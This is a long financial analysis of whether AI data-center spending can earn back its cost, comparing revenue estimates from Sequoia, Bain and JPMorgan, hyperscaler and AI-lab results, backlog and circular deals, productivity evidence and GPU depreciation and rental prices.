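The best-known estimate is $600 billion a year, from *AI's $600B Question*, published in June 2024 by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia. Cahn started with Nvidia's annualized revenue of about $150 billion and doubled it, because GPUs make up about half the cost of a data center. He doubled the result again so that the companies renting the computing power could keep half their revenue after paying for it, a 50% gross margin.

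In July 2026, *AI's $1.5T Question* (Cahn, 2026) raised the estimate of required revenue to $1.5 trillion. Cahn's calculation based on Nvidia chips gave the same number as doubling the roughly $750 billion that forecasters expected hyperscalers to spend on data centers that year. He expected the chip-based estimate to become too low, because memory prices had soared and more data centers were using chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

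Cahn's $600 billion is the revenue that one year's equipment must bring in over its whole life. His total for the years since ChatGPT's launch in 2022 is about $3 trillion. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* mistakenly treats the $600 billion as a yearly requirement. Cahn himself blurred the distinction in 2024, when he described a "$500B hole" after subtracting what AI companies might earn in a single year. The yearly reading becomes correct if spending stays level for long enough. If equipment lasts five years, five sets would be in use at once, each needing $120 billion a year, or $600 billion in total.

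The consulting firm Bain published a much higher estimate in September 2025. *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* projected that the world would need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, which would require about $500 billion of capex a year. Based on how much capex cloud companies can sustain relative to their revenue, Bain concluded that this spending would take $2 trillion of yearly revenue to support. It could identify $1.2 trillion, assuming companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested what they saved by using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. The remaining $800 billion had no obvious source.

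A year later, *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026) tripled Bain's estimate of the revenue needed, to $6 trillion a year by 2031. Bain now expected annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by then (The National, *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031*, 2026), and the ratio of revenue to spending was still four to one. Existing uses of AI could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year (Open Magazine, *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031*). Even the top of that range would leave a shortfall of $4.2 trillion (the Chinese financial news site 金融界, *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底*, 2026).

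JPMorgan's estimate, from a report of November 10, 2025, is far lower. Tom's Hardware's *J.P. Morgan calls out AI spend* quoted the bank as saying that a 10% return on its "modeled AI investments through 2030" would take about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", or $34.72 a month from every iPhone user. In January 2026, J.P. Morgan Asset Management repeated the figure but described it as a return on "current AI investments". That wording makes the target sound much harder to reach than it is, because the original estimate covered several more years of spending.

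In June 2026, JPMorgan raised its forecast of total AI capex through 2030 from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion, according to *What bubble?* (Estrada, 2026). At the same ratio of revenue to investment, the required revenue would rise to about $700 billion.

*The 12x Bet on AI* (Tunguz, March 2026) uses a calculation close to the payback condition. It starts with $431 billion of AI capex, three-quarters of what Tunguz expected five hyperscalers to spend in 2026. Depreciation over five years is $86 billion a year, and 5% interest adds $22 billion. Dividing the $108 billion total by a 60% margin, which leaves 40% of revenue for other costs, gives required revenue of $180 billion a year. With a three-year life, required revenue rises to $276 billion a year.

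### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates cover different amounts of spending and different periods, so their headline numbers are not comparable. The last column below makes them roughly comparable by showing the revenue needed over five years for every $100 of capex under each estimate.

| Estimate | Revenue needed | Spending covered | Revenue per $100 of capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payback condition, all lasting five years | $266 billion in the first year | $700 billion, once | $170 |
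| Cahn, July 2026 | $1.5 trillion over the equipment's life | About $750 billion, once | $200 |
| Tunguz, March 2026 | $180 billion a year | $431 billion, once | $209 |
| Bain, September 2025 | $2 trillion a year | $500 billion a year | $400 |
| Quinn, September 2026 | $6 trillion a year | $1.5 trillion a year | $400 |
| JPMorgan, November 2025 | $650 billion a year, forever | About $5.1 trillion in total | $64 |

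The estimates from Cahn, Tunguz and the payback condition are similar. Cahn's is somewhat higher than the payback condition's because he counted what final customers pay, including the share that goes to the company selling the AI product. Tunguz used a lower cost of capital but allowed more for running costs.

Bain's figure is twice as high because it describes a normal cloud business, whose revenue also pays for engineers, sales staff and research and leaves a healthy profit, rather than one that breaks even on its data centers. The two approaches give very different results for 2031. Goldman Sachs estimated AI capex at $765 billion in 2026, based on forecasts of chip sales rather than of demand for AI. If spending rose evenly from there to Bain's $1.5 trillion, the payback condition with a five-year life would require about $2.0 trillion of revenue in 2031, a third of Bain's $6 trillion.

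Bain's range for existing uses, $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, would then fall short of the cost by $0.2 trillion to $0.8 trillion instead of $4.2 trillion. This comparison understates the shortfall because it assumes that the data centers' owners receive every dollar customers pay. If they received half, existing uses would cover only 30% to 45% of the cost. Bain's forecast implies a shortfall either way, but $4.2 trillion is a poor measure of it.

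JPMorgan's figure is low because the bank assumes the revenue continues forever. A 10% return on $5.1 trillion is $510 billion a year, which leaves $140 billion of the $650 billion for running costs and replacing equipment. Replacement alone would cost far more than that. If 60% of the money goes into servers that last five years and 40% into buildings that last 20, depreciation would be about $714 billion a year, more than the entire $650 billion. Under the payback condition, the same investment would need about $1.4 trillion a year. The $650 billion is therefore better read as a minimum, and commentators who cite it as evidence of an impossible burden have picked the least demanding of these estimates.

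### Spending that pays off in other ways

Some of the capex serves older businesses such as search and retail rather than AI. St. Amant and colleagues put the AI share at about 75% for the five largest spenders. Applying that share lowers the $1 trillion requirement to about $750 billion.

AI equipment often earns money that companies don't report as AI revenue. Tunguz acknowledged in a footnote that his calculation left out AI that hyperscalers use themselves, in search, recommendations and their own engineering. Meta is the clearest case, because better AI increases its advertising revenue and it reports that money only as advertising. Wang and Chen list this as an unsolved measurement problem, since public companies often bundle AI with cloud or software sales. Comparing a hyperscaler's full capex with its reported AI revenue therefore understates the return by an amount outsiders cannot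 calculate.

A hyperscaler can count everything it saves by using AI itself toward its return, but when a customer saves money, the hyperscaler gains only what the customer pays for the AI. In August 2025, Citi analysts estimated that using AI for customer service, coding assistance and searching company documents could save businesses $275 billion a year, Morningstar reported. If AI sellers collected 20% of those savings, the share that InvestorPlace assumed, they would receive $55 billion a year.

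AI spending can also protect existing revenue. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* describes the spending as partly defensive, because companies that miss the change could lose their dominance. Suppose a search company earns $100 billion a year and would lose $40 billion of that if it ignored AI. Spending $30 billion a year to prevent the loss is sensible, because the company ends up with $70 billion instead of $60 billion. But its shareholders are still $30 billion a year worse off than before AI, and its ROIC falls because it needs more capital to earn less. Wang and Chen similarly argue that defensive capex can destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return.

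Protecting existing revenue is a good reason for a company to spend, but it is weak evidence that returns will be unusually high. The amount protected is also nearly impossible to check, because nobody can observe how much revenue the company would have lost without the spending.

### Comparing revenue and capex in the same year

Dubach's case rests largely on a simpler ratio, direct AI revenue to AI capex. Using estimates available in February 2026, he put revenue at $40 billion to $60 billion in 2025, against about $300 billion of capex, and expected $80 billion to $120 billion against $450 billion in 2026. That is about 25 cents of revenue per dollar of capex, which Dubach did not consider sustainable for a business.

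This year's revenue comes mostly from equipment bought in earlier years, when the companies were spending much less. If spending is level and all the equipment lasts five years, the companies need $1.65 of revenue for each dollar of that year's capex to meet the payback condition. If capex has instead grown by 75% a year for five years, close to the four largest hyperscalers' capex growth in 2026, they need about 77 cents. The delay between paying for a data center and billing customers for it lowers the required revenue further.

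Bain's ratio of four dollars of revenue to each dollar of capex can be misleading. If AWS's share of Amazon's capex is the same as in the third quarter, AWS is spending about $160 billion in 2026. Its run-rate revenue is only about $1.15 per dollar of that spending, yet it is very profitable.

Growth explains only part of the gap, though. On Dubach's numbers, 25 cents is only a third of the 77 cents required. A fairer test compares the equipment bought in one year with the revenue added in the next. At the rate in the first table, $300 billion of AI capex in 2025 would need about $114 billion of revenue in its first full year, or $96 billion with longer-lived buildings. Dubach's midpoints imply that revenue increases by only $50 billion. But his revenue estimates were probably too low, since by July Cahn was citing a rumored run rate of $60 billion for the AI lab Anthropic alone.

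### Starting from costs or from wages

Calculations based on costs show how much revenue AI needs, but not whether customers will pay that much. Those based on wages or productivity estimate the value AI could create without showing how much of it AI providers would receive. According to Fortune (2025), Goldman Sachs analysts estimated in October 2025 that AI's productivity gains in the United States would bring owners of capital an income with a present value of $8 trillion, with a plausible range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion. They concluded that the total amount of investment was not a concern. But those gains would go to the owners of every kind of business, including the airlines and insurers that use AI, and the hyperscalers can recover their costs only from the share that customers pay them.

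To earn the $1 trillion of revenue that the sceptics require, AI would have to automate about 16% of knowledge work, based on InvestorPlace's figures of $32 trillion in wages and a 20% share for sellers. If the data centers' owners receive only half of what customers pay, AI would have to automate 31%.

InvestorPlace expected 40%, which is well above that, but for a mature industry 20 years from now. A steady rise to 40% over that period would reach only 10% after five years, giving sellers $640 billion a year. At that pace, the first generation of servers would not cover its costs, even on the supporters' own assumptions. The supporters accept early losses for the sake of later profits. The sceptics leave those profits out and require each generation of equipment to pay for itself before it wears out.

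## How much does AI earn now, and who is paying?

All three of the largest cloud businesses grew faster as 2026 went on. In February, Jassy pointed to AWS's 24% growth as a sign that Amazon's investment was starting to pay off, according to Oninvest's *"Staggering" $660 billion in AI spending by bigtechs has heightened market anxiety* (2026). By the third quarter, AWS was growing by 39%, its fastest rate in nearly five years, and Google Cloud had doubled its revenue in a year. The first-quarter figures below come from Gerut's *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (2026), and the third-quarter figures come from Amazon and from 罗's *Alphabet盘后跌超9%，三季度营收利润不及预期* (2026).

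| | Growth on a year earlier, Q1 2026 | Growth on a year earlier, Q3 2026 | Revenue, Q1 ($ billion) | Revenue, Q3 ($ billion) | Operating profit, Q3 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 28% | 39% | 37.6 | 46.0 | 17.8 |
| Google Cloud | 63% | 103% | 20.0 | 30.7 | 11.1 |
| Azure | 40% | 48% | not published | 33.2 | not published |

Microsoft reported Azure's growth rate for the first quarter but not its revenue. 罗 put Azure's third-quarter revenue at $33.2 billion. Microsoft's wider cloud business, which includes online Office subscriptions, grew 26% in the last quarter of 2025 and 30% in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue reached $63.9 billion.

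AWS and Google Cloud together took in about $28.5 billion more in the third quarter than a year earlier, or $114 billion at a yearly rate. That happens to equal the first-year revenue needed from the roughly $300 billion of AI equipment bought in 2025 to meet the payback condition. The comparison leaves out Azure, Oracle and Meta, but it also includes a lot of growth that has little to do with AI. AWS added about $52 billion of yearly revenue in the 12 months to September, and in July its entire AI business had a run rate of only about half that.

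Jassy would credit AI with some of the rest. He argues that companies move their data to AWS, run AI on it there, and then need more ordinary computing and storage, as 鲍 (2026) reported in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That is plausible, but Amazon has not said how much of its ordinary cloud growth comes from this.

Google Cloud and AWS are both very profitable, with operating margins of 36% and 38.6%. These margins include depreciation on equipment in use but not on equipment that isn't yet in service, so depreciation will rise even if the companies stop buying. Jassy said in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast, so for now AWS's revenue depends mostly on how quickly Amazon can build.

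### Meta's advertising

Meta has to earn its return mainly through advertising. Its ad revenue grew 26% to $63.1 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta showed 10% more ads and charged 14% more for each one. The higher price would be consistent with AI helping Meta pick better ads, because advertisers pay more when more viewers buy something. But ad prices also rise when advertisers have more to spend.

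Google's search revenue and Amazon's advertising revenue both grew by only 12%, as Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. If Meta's ad revenue had grown at that rate, it would have been about $7 billion lower in the quarter, or $28 billion lower over a year. That gives a rough idea of how much AI might be adding, although Google and Amazon also use AI in their advertising, and Meta differs from them in many other ways.

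Some of Meta's gain may also have come from its rivals. Google's search growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and some investors feared that AI was hurting the business. Revenue that moves from Google to Meta helps pay for Meta's data centers but leaves Google with less money for its own.

Meta (2026) reported that quarterly revenue rose by $13.4 billion and costs by $20.9 billion, which cut its operating margin from 40% to 20%. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes part of the increase in costs to billions of dollars in legal settlements, so the fall in the margin exaggerates the cost of AI. In April, an analyst had asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, what signs would show that the spending was on track to earn a return. "That's a very technical question," he replied, and said that Meta was watching whether it was building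 leading models and products.

### Revenue and losses at the AI labs

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares on the stock market. An amended filing in November added third-quarter results. The table uses figures from *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

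| Anthropic, 2026 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Growth on the previous quarter | – | 144% | 47% |
| Operating profit ($ billion) | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, and multiplying it by four gives an annual run rate of $68 billion. But quarterly revenue grew by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the slowdown to a temporary decline in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals' and expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

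Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on computing power rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which also excludes pay in shares, fell from 19% to 15% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

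Anthropic's net losses are a poor measure of its business. It lost $80.7 billion in the first half and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because it had issued convertible notes, which are debt that turns into shares. When the company's value rises, so does the value of the shares it owes, and accountants record the increase as a loss. The noteholders, including Amazon, made a corresponding gain.

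OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic spent $1.03.

The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) reports this finding and OpenAI's reply that it was "rapidly growing". Two months are too few to establish a trend, especially after a year of fast growth. But flat revenue matters because OpenAI has signed contracts for computing power that it can pay for only if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it.

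### Gross and net counting

OpenAI told investors that its annualized revenue for September was almost $50 billion, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, initially reported that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion and that its sales to businesses had more than doubled since July. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected the revenue figure to $50 billion. The higher figure had been adjusted upward to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

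Suppose a bank pays $100 to use a lab's model through a cloud company, which keeps $25 and passes on $75. Under gross counting, the lab reports $100 of revenue and a $25 cost, while under net counting it reports only $75 of revenue. If the lab's other costs are $60, it makes $15 either way, but its profit margin is 15% under gross counting and 20% under net.

Accounting rules allow either method, depending mainly on which company controls the service before the customer receives it. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses the gross method for sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Its $68 billion therefore looks about a third larger than OpenAI's $50 billion, although the two companies were probably about the same size in September on a gross basis. The combined total of $118 billion also includes some money that the cloud companies keep.

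### How firm is the backlog?

Backlog is money customers have contracted to pay for services they have not yet received. Hood cited Microsoft's backlog when an analyst asked about returns. Microsoft had $677 billion at the end of September and AWS had $578 billion, more than double its level a year earlier. Google Cloud had $462 billion in April, and Alphabet's chief financial officer expected just over half of it to become revenue within 24 months.

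A backlog grows when customers sign new contracts faster than the company delivers on old ones. Microsoft's backlog was 73% higher than a year earlier but about the same as in June, so new contracts since then had only just replaced the revenue it delivered. Its new commercial bookings fell 12% from a year earlier.

Most of the increase in Microsoft's backlog came in a single quarter. The 73% rise implies a backlog of about $391 billion in September 2025, and by December it had reached $625 billion. OpenAI owed 45% of that, or about $281 billion, so it probably accounts for most of the increase that quarter.

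The other cloud companies depend on the same few customers. The commitments in the table come from different dates, and some may not count as backlog, so they give only a rough idea of each lab's share.

| | Backlog ($ billion) | Known commitments from AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 677 (September 2026) | OpenAI, about $281 billion (December 2025) |
| AWS | 578 (September 2026) | OpenAI, over $100 billion; Anthropic, over $100 billion |
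| Google Cloud | 462 (April 2026) | Anthropic, about $121 billion (November 2026) |

*Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion or more. Adding OpenAI's commitments to Microsoft and Amazon brings the total to about $650 billion, or 38% of the backlog that the three cloud companies present as secured revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in less than $120 billion a year.

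Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at $518 billion in September and reported that Anthropic largely could not cancel them. The title suggests a take-or-pay contract, under which a customer pays for the agreed amount even if it uses less. Some of Anthropic's other contracts are easier to end, including those with SpaceX, which can end with 90 days' notice.

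By November, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. They run over about two decades, so equal annual payments would be about $45 billion, or two-thirds of Anthropic's current revenue. The actual payments will be uneven, but Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it can probably cover the next few years' payments even if its growth slows further.

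OpenAI's promises are harder to rely on. Its commitments to Microsoft and AWS alone exceed seven years of its current revenue, and it already spends twice what it earns. Cloud companies that count on OpenAI's contracts therefore also depend on OpenAI's investors. When investors grew nervous in February, Oracle, another large supplier, said it had "high confidence" in OpenAI's ability to raise money and meet its obligations.

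If a lab stopped paying, its supplier could rent the servers to someone else. That would be easy in late 2026, with demand above supply, but a large lab is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak and spare computing power is cheap. A binding contract would then offer little protection, because the supplier would recover very little by suing a customer that has run out of money.

### One dollar through a circular deal

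Some of the money that labs spend on computing comes from their computing suppliers. By April, for example, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper, when investors valued the whole company at $380 billion. Amazon then invested another $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years.

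Suppose Amazon pays $1 for new Anthropic shares, and Anthropic spends that dollar at AWS. Amazon has its dollar back and owns the shares. AWS reports $1 of revenue and, at its usual margin, about 39 cents of operating profit, although nobody outside the two companies has paid anything. Amazon's free cash flow also rises, because Anthropic's payment counts as cash from operations, while the share purchase is neither an operating cost nor capex.

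The arrangement is legal, and Amazon does supply the computing power. In effect, it has bought the shares with computing power that cost it about 61 cents to provide. This could be an excellent deal if Anthropic succeeds, but if it fails, the revenue AWS reported will turn out to have been a loss on an investment.

Investments in AI labs can also raise a cloud company's reported profit directly. Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025 included a $9.5 billion pre-tax gain on Anthropic. A year later it had no such gain, and its net income fell slightly even though its operating income rose by more than 60%. Operating income is therefore a better guide than net income to whether the data centers are earning money.

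Double counting can happen even when the money comes from an outside customer. Suppose a bank pays Anthropic $1 to use Claude, and Anthropic spends 60 cents of it at AWS. Anthropic reports revenue of $1 and AWS reports 60 cents. Adding the two gives $1.60 of "AI revenue", but the bank paid only $1. The $1 is the right figure for measuring how much customers spend on AI, while the 60 cents is the right one for testing whether data centers cover their cost, because that is what their owner received.

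Hyperscalers also buy from one another. In October, Amazon listed Meta, Oracle and Nvidia among the companies that had signed new agreements with AWS. Money that Meta pays AWS is revenue for Amazon but a cost for Meta, so it doesn't help the industry as a whole recover its AI spending until Meta earns it back from advertisers.

Defenders of these deals reply that the labs have their own customers, and for Anthropic the evidence is strong. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion, and that it generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026. Customers have therefore paid for nearly all of its computing so far. Even if Anthropic spent all of Amazon's latest $25 billion investment at AWS, that would cover at most a quarter of its commitment there.

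OpenAI's customers pay for about half of what it spends. Investors cover the rest, so the worry about circular financing applies much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Customers covered about 70% of the two labs' combined costs in the third quarter.

Those costs also limit how much cloud revenue can come from the labs. OpenAI and Anthropic together spent about $38 billion in the third quarter, while AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft's cloud business took in $141 billion. If the labs had spent all their money with those three companies, they would have supplied 27% of that revenue. The actual share was lower because the labs also pay salaries and rent computing power elsewhere. But they could account for much more of the growth, since the three businesses' quarterly revenue was about $43 billion higher than a year earlier, when both labs were far smaller.

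It is less clear who the labs' own customers are. Anthropic has more than 11,900 customers that spent at least $100,000 in the past year, including more than 1,900 that spent over $1 million and about 250 that spent over $10 million. If each customer had spent only the minimum for its group, they would have paid about $5 billion, a small part of the $33 billion that Anthropic earned in nine months. The remaining revenue could come from thousands of ordinary companies or from a few very large buyers. Some of those buyers may be start-ups paying with money from investors rather than from their own customers.

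In the largest planned deal of this kind, Nvidia was to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use Nvidia's chips in its data centers. By February 2026 it was clear that the deal had never materialized, Oninvest reported, citing the Financial Times. That removed one large circular deal, but Nvidia still funds companies it does business with. Earlier in 2026 it invested $2 billion in Lumentum, which makes lasers that carry data inside data centers. That investment funds production of parts the industry needs rather than purchases of Nvidia's chips, so it doesn't inflate Nvidia's sales in the same way.

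### Do the customers gain?

AI revenue will last only if customers get more out of AI than they pay for it. Their spending is the simplest evidence that they do. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Fortune 500 companies spend nearly seven times as much as a year ago on Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to AI models. Companies rarely increase spending that much on something they consider useless, although some may be experimenting with budgets they will later cut.

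Customers are also benefiting from lower prices. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, roughly 5% of its second-quarter revenue. Increased use added about ten times as much revenue as these reductions took away.

InvestorPlace assumes that sellers collect 20% of the value of automated work. At that rate, customers would need about $590 billion of benefits a year for the two labs to earn their current $118 billion. That is about 1.8% of the world's $32 trillion of pay for knowledge work, compared with the 16% needed for $1 trillion of revenue. Modest gains for customers could therefore support today's revenue.

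Software development is the best place to look for those gains, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Each developer's average number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before accepting, doubled. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise.

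This is good evidence that AI can speed up coding without an obvious fall in quality, but weaker evidence of a financial return. Developers who have to double a count can do so by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and an error-free change may not be worth much to customers.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding per release.

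The gap between coding activity and releases affects how much a company should be willing to pay for AI. Suppose a team costs $1 million a year and normally produces ten releases, but produces 13 with AI. The three extra releases would otherwise have cost about $300,000, so that is roughly the most the AI is worth to the company, even though judging by coding activity would put the benefit at up to $1.8 million. If nobody downloads the extra releases, the AI is worth even less. If the company instead used a smaller team to keep producing ten releases, it would save about $230,000.

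Companies may get better at using the extra code, but they may need more reviewers, better tests or different products, and those changes take time. A survey of scientists suggests that other fields face a similar bottleneck. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026) asked 637 researchers in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. On average they thought it saved them nearly seven hours a week, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while only 25% said it had shrunk. The time savings are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, took part in the research. Enthusiasm for AI may have inflated those estimates, but it is less likely to explain the growing backlogs.

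Customer service offers a more direct measure, because a company that uses AI to answer calls can employ fewer people. Revelio Labs (2026) found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, though that doesn't prove chatbots caused it. The industry had grown for more than a decade and might have kept growing, so AI could have replaced more than 5.3% of jobs. But call centers are among the easiest workplaces to automate, and the fall so far is about a third of the 16% needed across all knowledge work.

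## How long will the chips keep their value?

Owners expect to use their AI chips for five or six years, so current AI revenue repays only part of what the chips cost. That assumption has a large effect on reported profit. Depreciation on $100 billion of servers is $33 billion a year over three years and $17 billion a year over six. The owner has already spent the cash, so the choice of schedule changes only how much profit it reports each year. On the six-year schedule, it reports $50 billion more profit in the first three years and $50 billion less in the next three.

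The chips keep their economic value only while they earn more than they cost to run. If they stop doing so after three years, the owner loses another three years of expected income and has to write off the $50 billion still in its accounts. Rajgopal (2026), an accounting scholar, argues in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the fact that old chips still work doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the investment earns enough.

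A loss of value can also be slow to appear in the accounts. US companies write equipment down only when the cash they expect from it, without discounting, falls below its accounting value. Suppose the servers have an accounting value of $50 billion after three years and should bring in $17 billion a year for three more. That adds up to $51 billion, so the company doesn't write them down, even though the cash is worth only about $42 billion at a 10% cost of capital.

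### What the companies assume

Alphabet's six-year useful life for servers is at the long end of the range. Microsoft uses four to six years for some servers, according to *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026). At the end of 2024, Amazon took a $920 million charge for retiring some equipment early. In January 2025, it cut the useful life of some other servers from six years to five because AI was speeding up technical change. According to Dubach, Amazon expected this cut to reduce its 2025 operating profit by another $700 million. That same January, Meta lengthened the useful life of some servers and network equipment to five and a half years.

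If 60% of the four largest companies' 2026 spending, or about $438 billion, goes to servers, depreciating them over five years instead of six would add about $15 billion a year to depreciation. The share spent on servers may be rising. Short-lived assets such as GPUs and CPUs made up two-thirds of Microsoft's capex at the end of 2025. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that they made up about three-quarters in the third quarter of 2026, partly because memory had become more expensive.

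### Michael Burry's $176 billion

Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against US mortgages became the subject of *The Big Short*, estimated in November 2025 that large technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. He estimated that this would inflate Oracle's profit by 26.9% (Fortune, 2025). *The $176 Billion Accounting Question at the Heart of the AI Boom* (Friedman, 2026) explains his reasoning. Five companies spread the cost of Nvidia's chips over five to six years, but Burry thinks the chips' economic life is two or three. Nvidia releases a new generation every 12 to 18 months, and Burry argues that each one makes the last less valuable.

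If Burry is right about how long servers last, his total is now too low. A three-year life would add $73 billion a year to depreciation on the $438 billion of servers. If purchases are spread evenly over 2026, the extra depreciation would reach about $183 billion by the end of 2028, not counting anything the companies bought in other years.

According to SemiWiki, Nvidia responded with a seven-page memo to Wall Street analysts that named Burry, and he replied that he stood by his analysis. In the memo, Nvidia denied resembling Enron or WorldCom, The Dig reported, but that denial does little to show how long a chip stays useful.

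Older chips may keep some of their value by moving to easier work. A lab may want the newest chips to train its best model, but older ones can still run finished models, adapt them to particular tasks or handle small research jobs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can also keep old hardware productive for longer. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month, has argued both sides. When Nvidia's Blackwell chips were replacing the older Hopper generation, he said, "You couldn't give Hoppers away." By September 2026 he was describing Nvidia's hardware as durable and in high demand among renters.

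### Do the chips wear out?

Physical failure is the weakest argument that the chips will have a short life. In *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, Zeoli (2026) traces the common claim that heavily used GPUs last one to three years to a single 2024 post quoting an unnamed Alphabet architect.

Another common figure, a 9% yearly failure rate, comes from Meta's paper on its Llama 3 model. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, the main Hopper chip, Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. That is about nine interruptions per hundred chips a year, but an interruption usually leads to a restart rather than a chip replacement.

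Replacement records from research computers show far lower rates. In its Delta cluster, the US supercomputing center NCSA replaced four of 448 A100s (the generation before the H100) over 895 days, or 0.36% a year, and two of 608 H100s over 146 days, or 0.82% a year. At 0.82% a year, about 95% of chips would survive six years, compared with only 57% at 9%. But two failed H100s are too few for a precise estimate, and five months of data can't show how often chips fail in their sixth year. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has better evidence on aging because it ran 27,756 older V100s at more than 80% utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4% of them ever had a serious memory error.

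Cloud companies have also kept old chips in service for a long time. Google retired the P100 nine years after its launch, and Microsoft retired the V100 after eight. An Alphabet infrastructure executive said in 2025 that the company's own seven- and eight-year-old chips were running at full utilization. The hardware can last six years, so the dispute is about how much people will pay to use it.

### What older chips rent for

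Resale prices would be the most direct evidence, but few used AI chips are sold. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the loan agreements of CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, forbid it to sell its GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. The best available test is therefore the rent a chip earns after its first contract ends.

The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked H100 rents since 2023. The table shows its index, which combines several kinds of rental, and the range of the middle half of prices for one-year contracts. The data come from its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

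| Dollars per H100 per hour | Composite index | One-year contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 4.44 | 2.15–2.45 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | not published | 2.10–2.70 |

The trend supported Burry's estimate when he published it, because the index had fallen by 57% in two years. A month earlier, Techzine's *GPU prices are sky-high, but poised to collapse* had reported that one H100 rental cost 88% less than in January 2024. Prices for one-year contracts reached their low that same month. By March 2026 they were almost 40% higher, and renters were renewing some H100s at the rates they had agreed to two or three years before, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. SemiAnalysis sells this data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from a busy market, but other sources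 also show that prices have stopped falling.

How much rents have recovered depends on the measure. The composite index was $2.75 in mid-September, slightly lower than a year earlier. The trading platform Ornn recorded $3.28 that month, up 22% in 30 days, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). In October, transactions averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Advertised prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay, so it is safer to say that rents have stopped falling than that they are soaring.

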